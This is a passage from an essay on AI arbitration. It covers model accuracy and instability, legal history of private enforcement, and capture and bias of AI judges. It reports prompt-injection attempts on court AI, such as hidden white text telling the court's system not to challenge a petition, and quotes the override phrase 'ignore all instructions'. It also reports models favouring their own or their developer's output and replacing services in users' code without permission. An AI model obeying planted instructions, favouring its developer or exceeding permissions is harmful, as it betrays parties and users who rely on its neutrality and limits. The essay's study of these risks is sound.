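| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

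GPT-5 made no mistakes in 200 runs, and Posner and Saran found its written reasons clear and accurate. This time, sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models.

GPT-4.1's score shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. It was right every time under South Dakota's test and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, perhaps because it always applied the law of the shared home state. A test that checked only whether it treated similar cases alike would have given it a perfect score.

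The judges' 52% may not be as poor a result as it looks. They had only 50 minutes, and many seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. When South Dakota's test pointed to the cap, only 18% of judges applied it if the passenger was the more sympathetic party, and 33% if the driver was. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were errors, because South Dakota's test leaves room for judgement.

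Two companies that want a predictable contract would probably prefer GPT-5 to these judges. But parties also appoint arbitrators to handle events they did not foresee when they wrote the contract, such as the wildfire that would cost the factory owner $80 under a smart contract. Being good at applying clear rules may not help much in those cases, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

### Asking the same question again

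Older models, at least, did less well on harder cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals on which the judges had disagreed, giving each model every case 20 times in identical words. The choice of winner varied between runs in 10.6% of cases for Claude 3.5, 43% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. The models agreed with the court's decision only 46–54% of the time. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound reasoning, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

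Newer models seem more consistent, though some still vary. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark the same Thai bar-exam essays repeatedly. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a small test outside the law, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. It reached the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs.

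Instability in an AI arbitrator's decisions matters more if the loser can pay for a second review. Suppose that review costs $20 and randomly reverses a $5,000 award 30% of the time. It is worth $1,500 to the loser on average, so every loser should ask for one.

A service can reduce this problem by deciding each case many times and taking the majority result. If the tiler has a 70% chance of winning a single run, the tiler has a 92% chance of winning the majority of 11 independent runs. This makes the award more predictable, but if the homeowner should have won, it makes the wrong result more likely.

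Losers can also argue back. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on examples chosen to be difficult, with tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered only 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25–71%, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments over ten turns altered 62–91%. Overall, arguing with the models made their verdicts less accurate.

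In an arbitration the other side would respond, so these figures probably overstate the danger. Still, an arbitrator should not discuss its decision with the loser alone. A fresh copy of the AI could hear the appeal without knowing who had won, and give both sides equal space. *Jagged Judges* also found that disagreement within a panel of models was the best easily obtained sign that a verdict would change under pressure. An arbitration service could send cases where the models disagree to a person.

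### Hidden instructions and invented citations

Some litigants already try to manipulate AI systems that read legal filings, and nobody knows how many attempts go undetected. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two Brazilian lawyers who were fined after a court found white text on a white background in their petition, telling the court's AI not to challenge the petition. Another Brazilian court sanctioned a lawyer in Bahia after its own AI tool detected a hidden instruction, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that a man representing himself in Connecticut lost his right to file documents electronically after trying the same trick.

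A service can easily block instructions hidden in white text by giving the AI only the text a human reader would see. Instructions in ordinary type, worded like part of a contract, are harder to stop. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found that protective filters reliably caught only the crudest attempts, which openly tell the AI to ignore its previous instructions.

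The models' own resistance to planted instructions may be a better defence. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), such instructions often backfired. In one version of the test, they raised Claude Haiku's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model counted them against the answer that contained them. A party might therefore plant instructions in a document that the other side will submit.

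Invented citations worked better in the same study, changing about 30% of the verdicts of every general-purpose model tested, including Claude Opus with its reasoning switched on. Software can look up every cited case in a legal database before the arbitrator reads the submissions.

Other influences are harder for a human reviewer to spot because the draft award may not mention them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges, most of them older models, often changed their verdicts because of superficial cues, such as who had supposedly written a text, without mentioning the cue in their reasons. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their reasons either. A reviewer can test an AI arbitrator for such influences by changing the parties' names or backgrounds and running the case again to see whether the result changes. This test wouldn't work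 on a human arbitrator, who would remember the first hearing.

### Evidence about a cracked floor

Suppose the homeowner says that the tiles cracked within a week and submits a convincing photograph. Suppose also that half of such complaints are true and that 90% of honest homeowners can produce such a photograph. If only 5% of dishonest homeowners can, the complaint is 95% likely to be true. If AI tools let 80% of them do so, the likelihood falls to 53%, barely above the 50% it was before the arbitrator saw the photograph.

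To guard against forgery, an arbitrator needs evidence from someone with no stake in the result, such as a supplier's delivery record or a report from an inspector who has seen the floor. Even a cleverer arbitrator needs this, because a good forgery may contain nothing that shows it is fake, however long the arbitrator studies the file. An inspection might cost $400, raising the price of a $100 procedure to $500. That is worth paying for a $5,000 claim, but not for a $600 one.

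Forethought would add a small penalty to the award when the AI is nearly certain that a party has submitted fraudulent evidence. A small penalty is unlikely to deter fraud. If a forged photograph raises the chance of winning $5,000 by 40 percentage points, it is worth $2,000 to the party who submits it. If the arbitrator catches one forgery in five, the penalty has to be at least $10,000 to offset that gain.

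Human arbitrators also face forged evidence, but they can question witnesses and inspect sites. The American Arbitration Association avoided some of this difficulty by starting its AI arbitrator on cases that need no live witnesses. Disputes over whether a company has secretly trained a forbidden AI model would probably need much more than documents.

### When a court will enforce the award

If the homeowner loses and refuses to pay, the tiler has to ask a court to enforce the award. For awards made abroad, the main law is the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined. Their courts must normally enforce a foreign award without hearing the dispute again. A court may refuse if

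- the arbitration agreement was invalid,
- the loser had no proper notice or no chance to present a case,
- the arbitrator decided something outside the agreement,
- the choice of arbitrator or the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement or, where they had none, the law of the place of arbitration,
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where it was made has set it aside, or
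- the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of that subject, or enforcement would violate its public policy.

An ordinary mistake about the law is not one of the listed grounds. The ground about procedure matters most for AI. If a contract promises a human arbitrator and the arbitrator leaves the decision to a chatbot, the losing party has a strong objection. If both sides knowingly chose an AI, that objection is much weaker, but national law can still put the award at risk. In France, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A French court could annul an award if AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it.

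On 22 April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award because of AI, the first reported annulment of this kind. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million because it missed a 90-day deadline. None of the legal authorities cited in the award existed. Jeanniot said that an AI tool had not made the decision and had only added supporting citations, which Jeanniot had not checked. The court concluded that Jeanniot had improperly delegated the decision and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

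The court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached and justified the decision, not because the result was wrong. The deadline may well have been a good reason to dismiss the claim. The court also said that arbitrators may use AI for help, and that a few bad citations on a minor point would not always justify annulment. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles the New York Convention's procedural ground, so courts in other countries may find the ruling useful.

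In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel a 29-page award that the arbitrator had issued over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final submissions. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* lists the customer's grounds for suspecting that the arbitrator had used AI, including facts in the award that nobody had presented and the arbitrator's remark about having used ChatGPT for writing. Bloomberg Government reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the arbitrator had relied on AI or whether that would be a reason to cancel the award.

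Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented cases. As AI tools make fewer such mistakes, arbitrators will more easily be able to let AI make the whole decision without anyone noticing.

Even an enforceable award may not satisfy the people it binds. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that more consistent decisions are not necessarily more acceptable to the public. Experience with AI might make people more willing to accept its decisions. In a survey reported in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not, although people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

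### What human review does to the price

The safest way to get an enforceable award is to have a human arbitrator make the final decision, as the American Arbitration Association does. But if the arbitrator charges $300 an hour, $100 pays for 20 minutes, which is hardly enough to read the contract and look at the photographs. Weighing the evidence properly would cost much more than $100, and an arbitrator who just signs the draft is doing roughly what the Quebec court objected to.

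Escrow can avoid this problem for small claims. If the homeowner deposited the $5,000 before the work began, the program can pay the tiler as soon as the AI decides, without the tiler going to court. A homeowner who thinks the AI was wrong then has to sue to get the money back. If suing costs $4,000 and has a 70% chance of success, it loses $500 on average, so the homeowner gives up. Court costs, which used to deter tilers from suing homeowners who refused to pay, would now deter homeowners from challenging the AI's award, even when it was wrong.

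## Merchant law and private courts as precedents for arbitration without a state

Private arbitration awards would be worth much more if winners never needed a court to enforce them. People who hope to do without state courts often cite medieval Europe, where private judges supposedly held merchants to their agreements without police to back them up.

These judges supposedly applied the *lex mercatoria*, or law merchant. *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) separates three claims about this law: that it was the same everywhere, that it was independent of rulers, and that it grew out of custom. The modern sense of the term dates from the 1960s, when multinational companies were increasingly taking disputes to arbitrators instead of national courts. Some legal scholars began to describe a "new lex mercatoria", a commercial law based on the shared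 practices of international trade that needs no state.

### A judge without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives the best-known explanation of how private judges could keep merchants honest. Its model is based partly on the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, which dominated European trade in the 13th century. Merchants there often promised to deliver goods later, and a cheat could be far away before the buyer noticed anything wrong.

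In a small town, gossip might be enough to deter cheats, because everyone would know whom to avoid. The model's merchants never meet the same partner twice and cannot see how anyone else's deals turned out. A judge supplies the missing information:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a fee to check whether the other has an unpaid award on record.
2. If neither has one, they deal.
3. If one cheats, the other can complain, at a further cost, but only if they paid for the check.
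4. The judge hears the complaint and orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat can refuse, but the judge records the unpaid award, and merchants who see it will not deal with the cheat again.

The condition in step 3 prevents free riding. If most merchants are honest, each is tempted to save the fee and rely on the others to check. But a merchant who skips the check can't complain, so the partner has a strong incentive to cheat.

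Suppose an honest deal earns each merchant $100, and cheating an honest partner earns $300. The check costs $20 and a complaint costs $50. A merchant expects to make four more deals, each worth $80 after paying for the check. The judge awards $250 against a merchant who cheats.

| What the merchant does | Gain now | Expected later gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals honestly | $80 | $320 | $400 |
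| Cheats and pays the award | $30 | $320 | $350 |
| Cheats and refuses to pay | $280 | $0 | $280 |

Honesty is the most profitable choice here, but it would not be if the award were too small or too large. With an award below $200, a cheat would come out ahead even after paying. With an award above $320, a cheat would rather give up all future trade than pay. Victims would then expect no payment and would not spend $50 on a complaint, so the judge would have nothing to record and cheats could keep trading.

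If *G* is the extra gain from cheating, *C* the cost of complaining, *J* the award, *N* the expected number of later deals, *V* the profit on an honest deal and *Q* the fee, the system works when

max(*G*, *C*) ≤ *J* ≤ *N* × (*V* − *Q*).

In this example, honesty is more profitable than cheating only if a merchant expects at least 2.5 more deals. Milgrom and colleagues also allow for value lost in paying an award, as when the loser has to sell land in a hurry. In their harshest example, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal, the check costs a third of the profit on an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in making it. Honesty is still more profitable for a merchant who expects at least nine more deals.

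When everyone follows these rules, nobody cheats or complains, and the only cost is the fee for the check. But the model assumes the judge always discovers the truth, which is much harder in a dispute like the one over the tiler's cracked floor.

### Bribes

The judge could also abuse the record, for example by demanding a bribe from an honest merchant and threatening to report falsely that the merchant has an unpaid award. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail even if the merchant has no way to warn anyone else.

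In their solution, merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand before every later deal and lose all future profit. Paying then makes sense only for a merchant who plans to cheat immediately, which earns at most $280 before the bribe. Refusing means missing one deal but keeping later trade worth $320, so the merchant refuses, and the judge loses a fee without collecting a bribe.

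This depends on what merchants expect, and it covers only one kind of bribe. A merchant who hasn't paid an award against him might bribe the judge to hide it. The merchant could then cheat again and share up to $280 with the judge, so both would gain. Milgrom and colleagues considered this the hardest kind of corruption to deter and left it unsolved. Today a judge could publish each award in a record that nobody can secretly alter, but a cheat could still bribe the judge to rule the wrong way.

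### Who enforced contracts at the fairs?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could seize goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and religious houses held courts at the fairs too, and foreign merchants sometimes chose these over the count's. One priory's court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last day of its term. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition gave each court a reason to judge fairly.

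Milgrom and colleagues gave public power some role, writing that the judge might be a local official and that the fairs' authorities imprisoned cheats they caught. But they wanted to explain how anyone could punish a merchant who had already left.

Sometimes the count did so by threatening to exclude people from the fairs. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne in 1242–3, he threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. The punishment in the model is also the loss of future trade, but here a ruler threatened it against a whole city, over a robbery rather than a broken contract. The fairs are therefore decent evidence that exclusion can put pressure on people beyond the reach of the police, but they give little support to the idea that private judges can manage without a ruler.

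The idea that merchants everywhere shared one law has even less support. As Kadens explains in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the phrase "law merchant" appeared in England in the late 13th century and mostly referred to special procedures in certain courts. In a charter of 1303, the king promised merchants speedy justice under the law merchant, but told officials to judge contracts by the customs of the fair or town where they were made. The idea of a universal law came largely from 17th-century English writers arguing about which courts should hear commercial cases.

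Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, adds that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Customs varied from place to place, and merchants relied on brokers to deal with the differences. Some defenders make the milder claim that merchants' law was largely customary and essentially similar everywhere. Dyble replies that they mistake a long process, in which merchants' practices shaped the law, for a body of law that existed at a particular time.

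Whether merchant law was universal matters less for AI arbitration than the dispute over its enforcement. Two companies can write the rules they choose into their contract, so they don't need a universal commercial law, but they still need a reason to obey the arbitrator.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Hundreds of the traders' letters and other papers survive because people left them in a storeroom at a Cairo synagogue.

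The economic historian Avner Greif argues that Maghribi traders kept their agents honest mainly by sharing information and refusing to hire cheats. Even a merchant who had lost nothing would have a selfish reason to join the boycott, because an agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose by cheating again.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, describes Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem suspected of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. The case shows how severe the punishment was and how hard it is to appeal against gossip.

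In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) replied that the Maghribis used courts. The traders usually went to Jewish courts first and could then turn to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make debtors pay. Many of the traders' partnerships were formal legal contracts. In the 2012 version of the paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a web of trusted associates helped to enforce agreements, but deny that it had a clear membership or excluded outsiders. They conclude that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

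Greif answers that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. The question is whether courts kept distant agents honest, and he finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the court cases his critics cite. In one collection of 745 documents, at most six are court papers from trade disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie object that papers from Muslim courts, which were in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue. Greif replies that many papers in Arabic script did, including plenty about other kinds of legal business.

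The small number of cases can't settle the argument, as Greif himself recognises, because a court that deters cheating hears few cases about it. The details of particular disputes are more informative. Around 1040 a merchant in Old Cairo accused Yaḥyā, an agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. The merchant had complained to a court several times without result, and threatened to publicise the matter in Jewish communities "in east and west". Yaḥyā wrote that people turned hostile and that his debtors were withholding payment. According to Yaḥyā, the local Jewish leader said this accuser had behaved that way before. The court seems to have mattered here mainly because it made the accusation public.

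Goldberg (2012) says the Maghribi merchants used both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of their letters and argues that reputation could have supported their trade with little or no help from public courts. In Bernstein's account, the traders formed local clusters, and a few people with contacts in several clusters carried news between them. If so, private enforcement can work among many distant traders who do not form one close-knit group. Reputation probably provided much of the enforcement, but the Maghribis are not an example of trade without courts.

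### Diamonds and cotton

Modern trade associations provide clearer evidence because their rules are in writing. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members agree to take their disputes with each other to the club's own arbitrators. The club keeps the matter private if the loser pays, but otherwise it can suspend or expel the loser and notify diamond exchanges around the world. It can also punish members who go to court instead.

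Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) finds a similar system among American cotton merchants and mills. Their associations have detailed trading rules and their own arbitrators, and a member who ignores an award risks expulsion. People in the industry also share information about who keeps agreements, so a member who breaks one can lose business in addition to facing the formal penalty.

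Suppose a diamond dealer earns $200,000 a year from club membership and is ordered to pay $50,000 in arbitration. The dealer will pay without a court order, because expulsion would cost more than that within months. But expulsion is no threat to a dealer who plans to retire next week. If that dealer refuses to pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award, which courts normally do. Public law also protects the gems, since a dealer who stole a competitor's stones would face the police rather than an arbitrator.

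Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, similarly argues that medieval merchants' customs might have failed without public police power behind them. Private judges can make court cases rare, but in all of these examples some public authority remained to deal with people whom exclusion would not deter.

### Agents that can change their names

Private enforcement worked best where traders knew whom they were dealing with, expected to keep trading, stood to lose a valuable place in the trade, and could find out who had cheated. AI agents make cheating easier to detect, because they could check a record almost instantly and for almost nothing. In the merchants' example the gain is modest, since cutting the $20 fee to zero reduces the number of later deals needed to keep a trader honest from 2.5 to 2.

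Identity is a much bigger problem. A medieval merchant could not easily change identity, but an AI agent can get a new name in a moment. If the new name has a clean record, the agent can cheat, refuse to pay the award and return as a stranger. A high enough price for new names can make this unprofitable, and so can a bond. In the merchants' example, the price would have to be at least $200. An honest newcomer who expected to make five deals at $80 each would still pay that, but one who needed only a single deal would not.

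An agent's owner can replace the underlying model or change its instructions while keeping its name, so a new partner can infer very little from even a long record of honest deals. If each copy of an agent has its own record, a company can let one copy cheat, delete it, and keep trading through the others. But if all copies of a model share a record, one dishonest user can ruin the reputation of millions of other users.

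Shared punishment may still make sense when the model is at fault. A marketplace could suspend every agent running on a faulty model until the developer fixed it, much as the count threatened all the merchants of Piacenza to pressure their city. But if a company told its agent to cheat, punishing everyone else who uses the same model would be unfair and would put little pressure on the company.

Repeated dealing and membership also work differently for software agents. An agent that a company creates for one purchase has no later deals to lose, and the company loses nothing by deleting it. But the company may make thousands of purchases a year, so it would lose access to later deals if the marketplace excluded all its present and future agents.

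The award therefore has to bind the principal whenever the principal could keep the profit from cheating and discard the agent. This is possible in most deals made on credit or on a promise. The main exceptions are deals that require no trust, such as a simultaneous exchange of two digital assets or a contract with enough money in escrow to cover any breach. For other deals, the record should list awards under the principal's verified identity. If the principal is a company, the record may also need to name its owners, because they can replace a company that has unpaid awards against it almost as easily as they can replace an agent.

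Binding the principal still doesn't make every deal safe. Suppose a company's agents earn it $10,000 a year from small honest deals, and it expects to trade for another five years. Exclusion would cost it about $50,000, which is too little to deter it from cheating a partner for $1 million. A marketplace could cap each company's deals at the amount it would lose if excluded, and require a bond for anything larger.

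## Who controls the mediator and the arbitrator

Whoever runs a marketplace that can exclude companies and seize their bonds has a lot of power over those companies. So does whoever controls an AI mediator or arbitrator. The people who own it, pay for it or write its instructions may try to make it serve their own interests. This is called capture, and it can happen even to a system that looks neutral.

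### Three tests of neutrality

Neutrality can mean several things, and at least three of them are testable:

- The outcome does not change when the parties swap places.
- The operator gains nothing from who wins.
- No party can influence the system secretly.

An arbitrator can pass the swap test and fail the other two. Suppose the operator of an AI arbitrator instructs it to treat tiling work as accepted unless the customer complains in writing within seven days. A tester gives it an old dispute between Smith, a tiler, and Jones, a homeowner, then runs the case again with the names swapped. The tiler wins both times, so the names make no difference. But tilers write the contracts and choose the arbitration service, so the operator gets more business if its arbitrator favors tilers. A large tiling company could also persuade the operator to cut the seven days to three without any homeowner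 knowing.

### What two percentage points are worth

Suppose an arbitrator decides a million disputes a year between businesses and customers. Each is worth $1,000, the winner takes everything, and businesses deserve to win half. If a slight bias raises their share to 52%, they win 20,000 cases they should have lost, worth $20 million.

No customer could detect this from their own case, because the biased arbitrator decides 98% of cases as a fair one would. Even 2,000 or 3,000 published awards would barely reveal it. In a sample of 2,500, chance typically moves the win rate by about one percentage point, and in real life nobody knows that the fair win rate is 50%.

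A swap test is much more sensitive. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 disputes between two companies twice each, swapping the companies' places the second time. If the arbitrator is fair and consistent, each company wins exactly one run of every pair. If it has a two-point bias towards one company, that company wins both runs in about 40 pairs. But the test cannot detect a bias that favours businesses in general, as the seven-day rule favours tilers.

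The bias costs a customer with one dispute $20 on average. A business with 10,000 disputes a year gains $200,000, so it has a much stronger reason to find out which arbitrators favor it.

### The National Arbitration Forum

In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum was the largest provider of arbitration for debt collection in the United States. Card companies wrote arbitration into their contracts, so a customer who fell behind on payments could face a private arbitrator instead of a judge. Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum on 14 July. According to *Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the majority staff of a House Oversight subcommittee, the lawsuit alleged that the Forum had the same ultimate owners as the country's three largest debt collectors, which filed over half of the Forum's claims.

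Three days later the Forum agreed to give up consumer arbitration, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009) reports that the company blamed rising costs and pointed out that the lawsuit did not call its proceedings inherently unfair. The settlement let it keep its work on domain names, where it is still the second-largest provider.

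The congressional staff also examined 230 claims from a single debt buyer. The claims differed only in the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 claims they handled, and three others granted all 172 of theirs. In 160 of the claims, the creditor had notified the debtor so late that the Forum's rules allowed the arbitrator to dismiss the case. The three arbitrators who sided with the creditor granted 112 of these anyway.

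The totals show that the result could depend entirely on who decided the claim. They don't show how often creditors won overall, because the staff chose these files partly for decisions that seemed to conflict. Creditors had some control over who decided their claims, since they could remove an arbitrator with a form letter. In Maine, an arbitrator who dismissed many defective claims stopped receiving cases there, supposedly because a new rule required a Maine attorney.

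Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that consumers lost 94% of about 19,000 Forum cases in California, and that 28 arbitrators handled 90% of those cases. The loss rate is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. *Justice or Avarice* (2009), the reply by the House Oversight Committee's minority staff, cites evidence that creditors win 96–99% of debt cases in the courts of major American cities, where many debtors never appear. The small number of arbitrators is more suspicious, because the American Arbitration Association appointed 535 arbitrators to 930 consumer cases in 2006, according to the same reply.

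If a provider can choose among arbitrators who already disagree, it can influence outcomes by sending more cases to those who rule the way it wants, without bribing any arbitrator.

### When both sides choose the arbitrator

A possible remedy is to let both sides choose the arbitrator, as American brokerage firms and their customers already do. Each side receives the same random list of arbitrators and can strike out a limited number. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike those who favoured the other, and a reputation for favouring the industry would not help an arbitrator get chosen.

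Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 of these disputes and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. Firms learn from experience which arbitrators to strike out, and some reportedly keep private rankings. Customers do better with a lawyer who specialises in arbitration.

Arbitrators are paid only for the cases they get, so each has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others on the list, and the whole pool becomes friendlier to firms as a result. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40% of that difference comes from the shift in the pool, which even a well-informed customer can't avoid.

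AI could widen this gap in knowledge. A company could run its last 10,000 disputes through every AI arbitrator on the market and write the most favourable one into its contracts. A customer's AI delegate could do the same research if past disputes were public and the arbitrators were open to testing. This could make joint choice of an arbitrator much fairer, but it would not help a customer who has to accept the company's contract as written.

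### When one side chooses

In domain-name disputes, the trademark owner alone chooses which provider will hear the case. The law professor Daniel Klerman argues in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that this encourages "forum selling", in which providers compete for cases by favouring whoever brings them. His figures cover the system's first 18 months, from December 1999 to June 2001.

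| Provider | Share of cases | Trademark owner won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 60.4% | 80.0% | 56 days |
| National Arbitration Forum | 32.7% | 81.1% | 38 days |
| eResolution | 6.3% | 60.1% | 48 days |

eResolution, where trademark owners won least often, got few cases and later went out of business. Speed doesn't explain the pattern, because the slowest provider was the most popular. But with only three main providers, something else, such as WIPO's reputation, could explain it.

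Providers' win rates have since become more alike, so Adjibi and colleagues looked at the lawyers instead. Of 291 law firms and other representatives that regularly alternated between providers, 169 were more likely to choose a provider where they had recently won more often. Together with firms that switched provider straight after a loss, these accounted for 34% of disputes in which the trademark owner had a representative. This share is probably an upper limit, because a firm might send particular kinds of case to a provider for other reasons. Similar win rates offer little reassurance, since competition for the same customers could have shifted every provider in the same direction.

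### One change to every case

The operator of an AI arbitrator can influence every case at once by adding a sentence to its standing instructions, whereas a provider that uses human arbitrators has to steer claims towards particular people to influence outcomes. For example, an online marketplace could tell its AI arbitrator to accept the marketplace's delivery records unless the customer disproves them. That rule might be sensible, but customers can't object to it if they don't know it exists.

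Bias can also enter unintentionally. If a developer trained an AI arbitrator on past brokerage awards, it would learn from the decisions of arbitrators whom the firms had preferred, in a pool that had already shifted towards the firms. It might then apply the same bias more consistently than those arbitrators did. Treating the 230 debt claims consistently, for example, could have meant granting all of them.

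A government with legal power over the operator could also order it to change the instructions or hand over confidential interviews, and forbid it to tell the parties. A tiler and a homeowner would have little reason to worry about this, but a foreign company in a dispute with a state-owned one would have good reason to. A state would be reluctant to accept an arbitrator that its rival could control.

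### The same model as advocate and judge

One company's model could represent both the factory owner and the laundry owner and also decide their dispute. If only the factory's delegate runs on the arbitrator's model, the laundry owner may be at a disadvantage.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

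Shared mistakes may partly explain this. A model that has learned a false fact will put it in an answer and later mark that answer as correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test should compare how often a model prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from an equally capable model. That distinction is important for understanding the models, but a laundry owner can still lose because the arbitrator and the factory's delegate make the same mistake.

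Models may also favour their own work because they recognise its writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, which left no writing style to recognise. Their preference for their own choices disappeared when they judged blind. But labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whoever had chosen it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger favouritism when models recognised their own work. An arbitration service could therefore rewrite both sides' arguments in one plain format and hide which models had drafted them, though this would not remove mistakes the models share.

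Choosing a different model from the same developer may not prevent favouritism. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs of it in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

If both delegates and the arbitrator run on the same model, any advantage should roughly cancel out between the parties. The developer's own interests may still influence the result, for instance if the dispute involves one of its products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias in programming. They gave models 20 kinds of task for which several companies sold suitable services. Ten of the models had ties to one of those companies, and three had none. The unaffiliated models showed how often a model would choose a service simply because it was popular.

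Six of the ten affiliated models chose their own side's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents on whole projects, the gap reached 39.2 points. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models could replace services in users' existing code without permission.

Not every test finds such loyalty. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post about whether the technology behind today's chatbots would lead to artificial general intelligence, and estimated the probability that it would. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether the post was tagged with OpenAI, their developer, or had no tag. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when the post was tagged with Google, its developer, than when it had no tag.

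Choosing a cloud service is also very different from deciding a dispute, so these studies don't show that an AI arbitrator would side with its developer. But even a tenth of the 18.8-point gap would be close to the two-point bias that moved $20 million.

### Can users simply leave?

Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal. Krier thinks people will quickly identify and abandon "parasitic" agents because switching will take almost no effort, and that network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it, are far weaker for agents than for social media.

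This is plausible for a personal delegate, which can be useful whatever agents its user's friends have. Shahidi and colleagues call such a delegate a "bring-your-own" agent because its user takes it from one platform to another. They contrast it with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform supplies to its customers as a bowling alley supplies shoes. The platform's agent is easy to set up and can use the platform's private data, but it may steer customers towards what suits the platform, and they can't take it elsewhere. A bring-your-own agent is more likely to be loyal to its user, but the platform may give it slower or more limited access.

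Users may have good reason to stay with a disloyal agent. Suppose a travel site's own agent uses private data to find rooms that are $10 cheaper, but then steers customers towards rooms that cost $6 more. A customer who switched to a perfectly loyal agent without that data would be $4 worse off.

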